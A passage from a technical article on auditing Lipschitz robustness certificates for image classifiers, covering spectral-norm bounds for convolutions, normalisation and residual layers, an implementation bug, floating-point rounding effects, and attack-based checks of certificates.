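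The norm of the reshaped kernel therefore never exceeds the layer's true norm, but with 3 by 3 kernels and a stride of 1 it can be as low as a third of it. For ten such layers, the product of the true norms could be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 even if every reshaped kernel has norm 1.

If the image wraps around at its edges (circular padding), the auditor can use the same Fourier transform as the Cayley layer, which gives one small matrix per frequency. The convolution's norm is the largest of these matrices' norms, and Gram iteration can process all the matrices in parallel. For all the convolutions of ResNet18, this took Delattre and colleagues 0.039 seconds, compared with 185 seconds for decomposing every matrix. The resulting network bound was 1.47 times their reference value. An earlier method gave bounds up to 82% higher for single layers, and its network bound was 88 times the reference.

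Most networks surround the image with zeros instead, so the norm computed for circular padding can be slightly too low. For example, the kernel (1, −1) on a row of three pixels has norm 1.732 with circular padding but 1.802 with zero padding. Delattre and colleagues list a ResNet18 layer whose norm is 4.39 with circular padding and 4.41 with zero padding. Computing the circular norm for an image k − 1 pixels wider and taller fixes this. Zeros then separate the opposite edges, so the zero-padded convolution is part of the larger circular one and can't have a larger norm. In the example, k is 2, so the row becomes a ring of four pixels and the computed norm is 2.

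The bound needs a separate factor for padding that repeats the edge pixels. Repeating the border once puts each corner pixel in four places, which can double its contribution to the Euclidean length.

Stride is easier to handle because a larger stride or no padding only deletes rows and columns from the matrix of the full convolution, which can't raise its norm (*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, 2026). The value for a stride of 1 is therefore always a valid upper bound, though often a loose one. For one random 3 by 3 kernel with 64 channels, *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) gives exact norms of 38.14 at stride 2 and 31.93 at stride 4.

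The same table shows that a theoretical upper bound can fall below the exact norm when it is computed numerically. For a layer with 512 channels, one such formula gave 89.98, although the exact norm was 90.12. This is probably because the formula uses norms of reshaped kernels, and power iteration had not quite converged to those norms after 150 rounds.

### Preprocessing and the remaining layers

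Image pipelines often subtract a mean from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation. The subtraction doesn't affect distances, but dividing by 0.25 multiplies them by 4. A network with L = 1 on its normalised inputs therefore has L = 4 in original pixel units, and a radius of 0.141 becomes 0.035. If the colour channels have different standard deviations, the safe factor is 1 divided by the smallest one. Enlarging an image by copying each pixel into a 2 by 2 block also increases distances, by a factor of 2.

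The table shows what other common parts contribute to the bound, and how an auditor can notice them.

| Part | Factor | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, inference mode | Largest \|γ\|/√(variance + ε) | γ = 1, variance 0.04: about 5 | The stored variances are small |
| Batch normalisation, training mode | None that holds for a single image | – | An image's scores depend on the rest of the batch |
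| Dropout left on | 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of neurons it removes | p = 0.5: 2 | The same image gives different scores on each pass |
| Overlapping max-pooling | √(windows that share a pixel) | 3 by 3 windows, stride 2: 2 | One bright pixel appears in several outputs |
| Shortcut x + f(x) | 1 + constant of f | Ten blocks with f at 1: 1,024 | The code adds the branches without weights |

In batch normalisation, γ is a learned multiplier for each channel and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Delattre and colleagues remark that published bounds for whole networks rarely include batch normalisation's scaling factor. This factor is fixed at inference, so the auditor can multiply it into the preceding weights and take the norm of the result. This often gives a smaller bound than multiplying the two norms.

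For shortcut connections, the rule in Delattre and colleagues' appendix, as printed, gives too low a bound. If a block computes x + f(x), and f has Lipschitz constant c, the rule adds c to the constant of the network before the block. It should multiply that constant by 1 + c. For example, three blocks in a row that each compute x + x give an output of 8x, but the rule, starting from a constant of 1, gives a bound of only 4.

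A truncated Björck iteration usually leaves singular values below 1, which keeps the certificate valid, but the weaker correction in Parseval networks can leave them above 1. A full singular value decomposition of the exported matrix shows both errors. It is slow, but this matters little for dense layers because it runs only once.

### The fault that Orthogonium's tests found

Published layers can also be wrong. Boissin and colleagues tested every layer in Orthogonium. For convolutions, they built the complete matrix on 8 by 8 images, where the edges matter most, and computed all its singular values. They used these exact values to check faster methods that also work on large images. For activations and residual blocks, they computed the matrix of derivatives at random inputs and checked that its norm was at most 1.0001. For layers with weights, they repeated the check after ten training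 steps.

Boissin and colleagues mention critical errors in existing implementations but name only one, in the original Householder activation. This activation leaves a vector unchanged if it lies on one side of a plane and reflects it across the plane if it lies on the other, which should preserve its length. The original code lacked a factor of 1/√2, so the activation's Lipschitz constant was √2 instead of 1. In a network with ten such activations, the true bound would be 32 times the claimed one. After the correction, all singular values were within 0.00001 of 1.

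They also point out that the proof for SOC, the layer based on the matrix exponential, assumes circular padding, while its code uses zero padding. They consider the effect hard to determine. It may be harmless, because with zero padding the convolution's matrix still satisfies Aᵀ = −A, so its exponential is still orthogonal, provided that the code reapplies the padding for every term of the series.

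A network that passes these tests still needs an audit, because derivatives at random inputs can miss the point where an activation is most sensitive. Boissin and colleagues also allow singular values to be off by up to 0.005 for some methods, an error that could raise the bound to 1.10 over 20 layers.

### Rounding errors

The certificate assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Rounding can move the scores of two inputs apart by a small fixed amount however close the inputs are, so the network as run has no finite Lipschitz constant. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) used rounding errors to find adversarial examples inside the certified radii of linear classifiers and of a network checked by a well-known verifier.

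Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that the slack in a Lipschitz bound does not, in principle, absorb floating-point errors. In 32-bit arithmetic, he found false certificates on three normally trained networks, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. He also searched at the usual test radii and found none for any test image. In 16-bit arithmetic, the radii at which false certificates appeared rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009.

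An attacker who controls the weights can make rounding errors large enough to invalidate certificates. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted its effect at the output. In exact arithmetic the two changes nearly cancel, and biases don't affect the Lipschitz constant. But near one million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes most of the small differences between images. The classifier still had 98.33% accuracy, and an exact-arithmetic certifier passed 9,549 of 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3. Murray refuted 24 of these certificates. On similarly altered networks, he refuted 204 certificates for clothing images and 370 for CIFAR-10. Very large biases are therefore a reason to suspect a network from an untrusted source.

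His remedy keeps L and adds an allowance for rounding. A prediction passes at radius ε only if, for every competing class,

gap > L_gap · ε + E₁ + E₂,

where L_gap is the constant for that gap, E₁ bounds the rounding error at the image itself and E₂ bounds it anywhere within ε. The allowance can be tightened by running the network once in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring how large its internal values really are. The table gives certified accuracy for 32-bit networks:

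| Dataset | Radius | Rounding ignored | Worst-case allowance | Allowance with 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

Rounding affects CIFAR-10 most because its images have large norms compared with the test radius. Rounding errors grow with the norm of the input, while the error allowed in the certificate depends on the radius. A network with the same hidden layers lost little on handwritten characters. The method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, and rounding had no effect in 64-bit arithmetic. A network trained in a 16-bit format, such as LipNeXt, should therefore run at higher precision during certification.

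Computing the norm also introduces rounding errors. Tobler and colleagues avoided them by running Gram iteration with exact fractions, which took 17 minutes for a digit classifier and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. Murray ran the slowest matrix products in 64-bit arithmetic, bounded their rounding errors and added those bounds to the result. This cut the CIFAR-10 time to 19.5 seconds and matched the exact method to within a few parts in 100 billion. A proof assistant has checked his theory, but not the Python program that implements it.

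### What an attack can prove

The final step is to attack every certified image within its certified radius. If any attack succeeds, the certificate contains an error, such as a wrong norm, a forgotten preprocessing step or an arithmetic mistake. The certificate may still be wrong even if every attack fails, since a better attack might succeed.

Attacks are also poor at detecting moderate errors. The product bound is usually loose, so an image with a claimed radius of 0.141, when only 0.116 is justified, may be safe up to 0.3, and no attack would reveal the mistake. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, Murray's exact-arithmetic check certified 46.1% of the test images, counting both correctly and incorrectly classified ones, and attacks broke 33.4%. The remaining 20.5% were neither certified nor broken, and a certifier could wrongly pass many of them without any attack exposing the error.

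A more sensitive test doesn't wait for the predicted class to change. The auditor searches for two inputs x and x′ that make

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

as large as possible, using the same gradient methods as an attack. Any ratio above the claimed L refutes the bound, even if both inputs get the same label.

Both tests should run on the complete deployed system, with distances measured in original pixel units. Rounding can make a perturbation seem shorter than it is, so Murray rechecked every pair of images in exact arithmetic before counting it as a counterexample. After confirming a violation, the auditor can find a faulty layer by feeding both images through the network and checking whether any layer stretches the distance between them by more than its bound allows. If none does, the audit combined the layers' bounds incorrectly.
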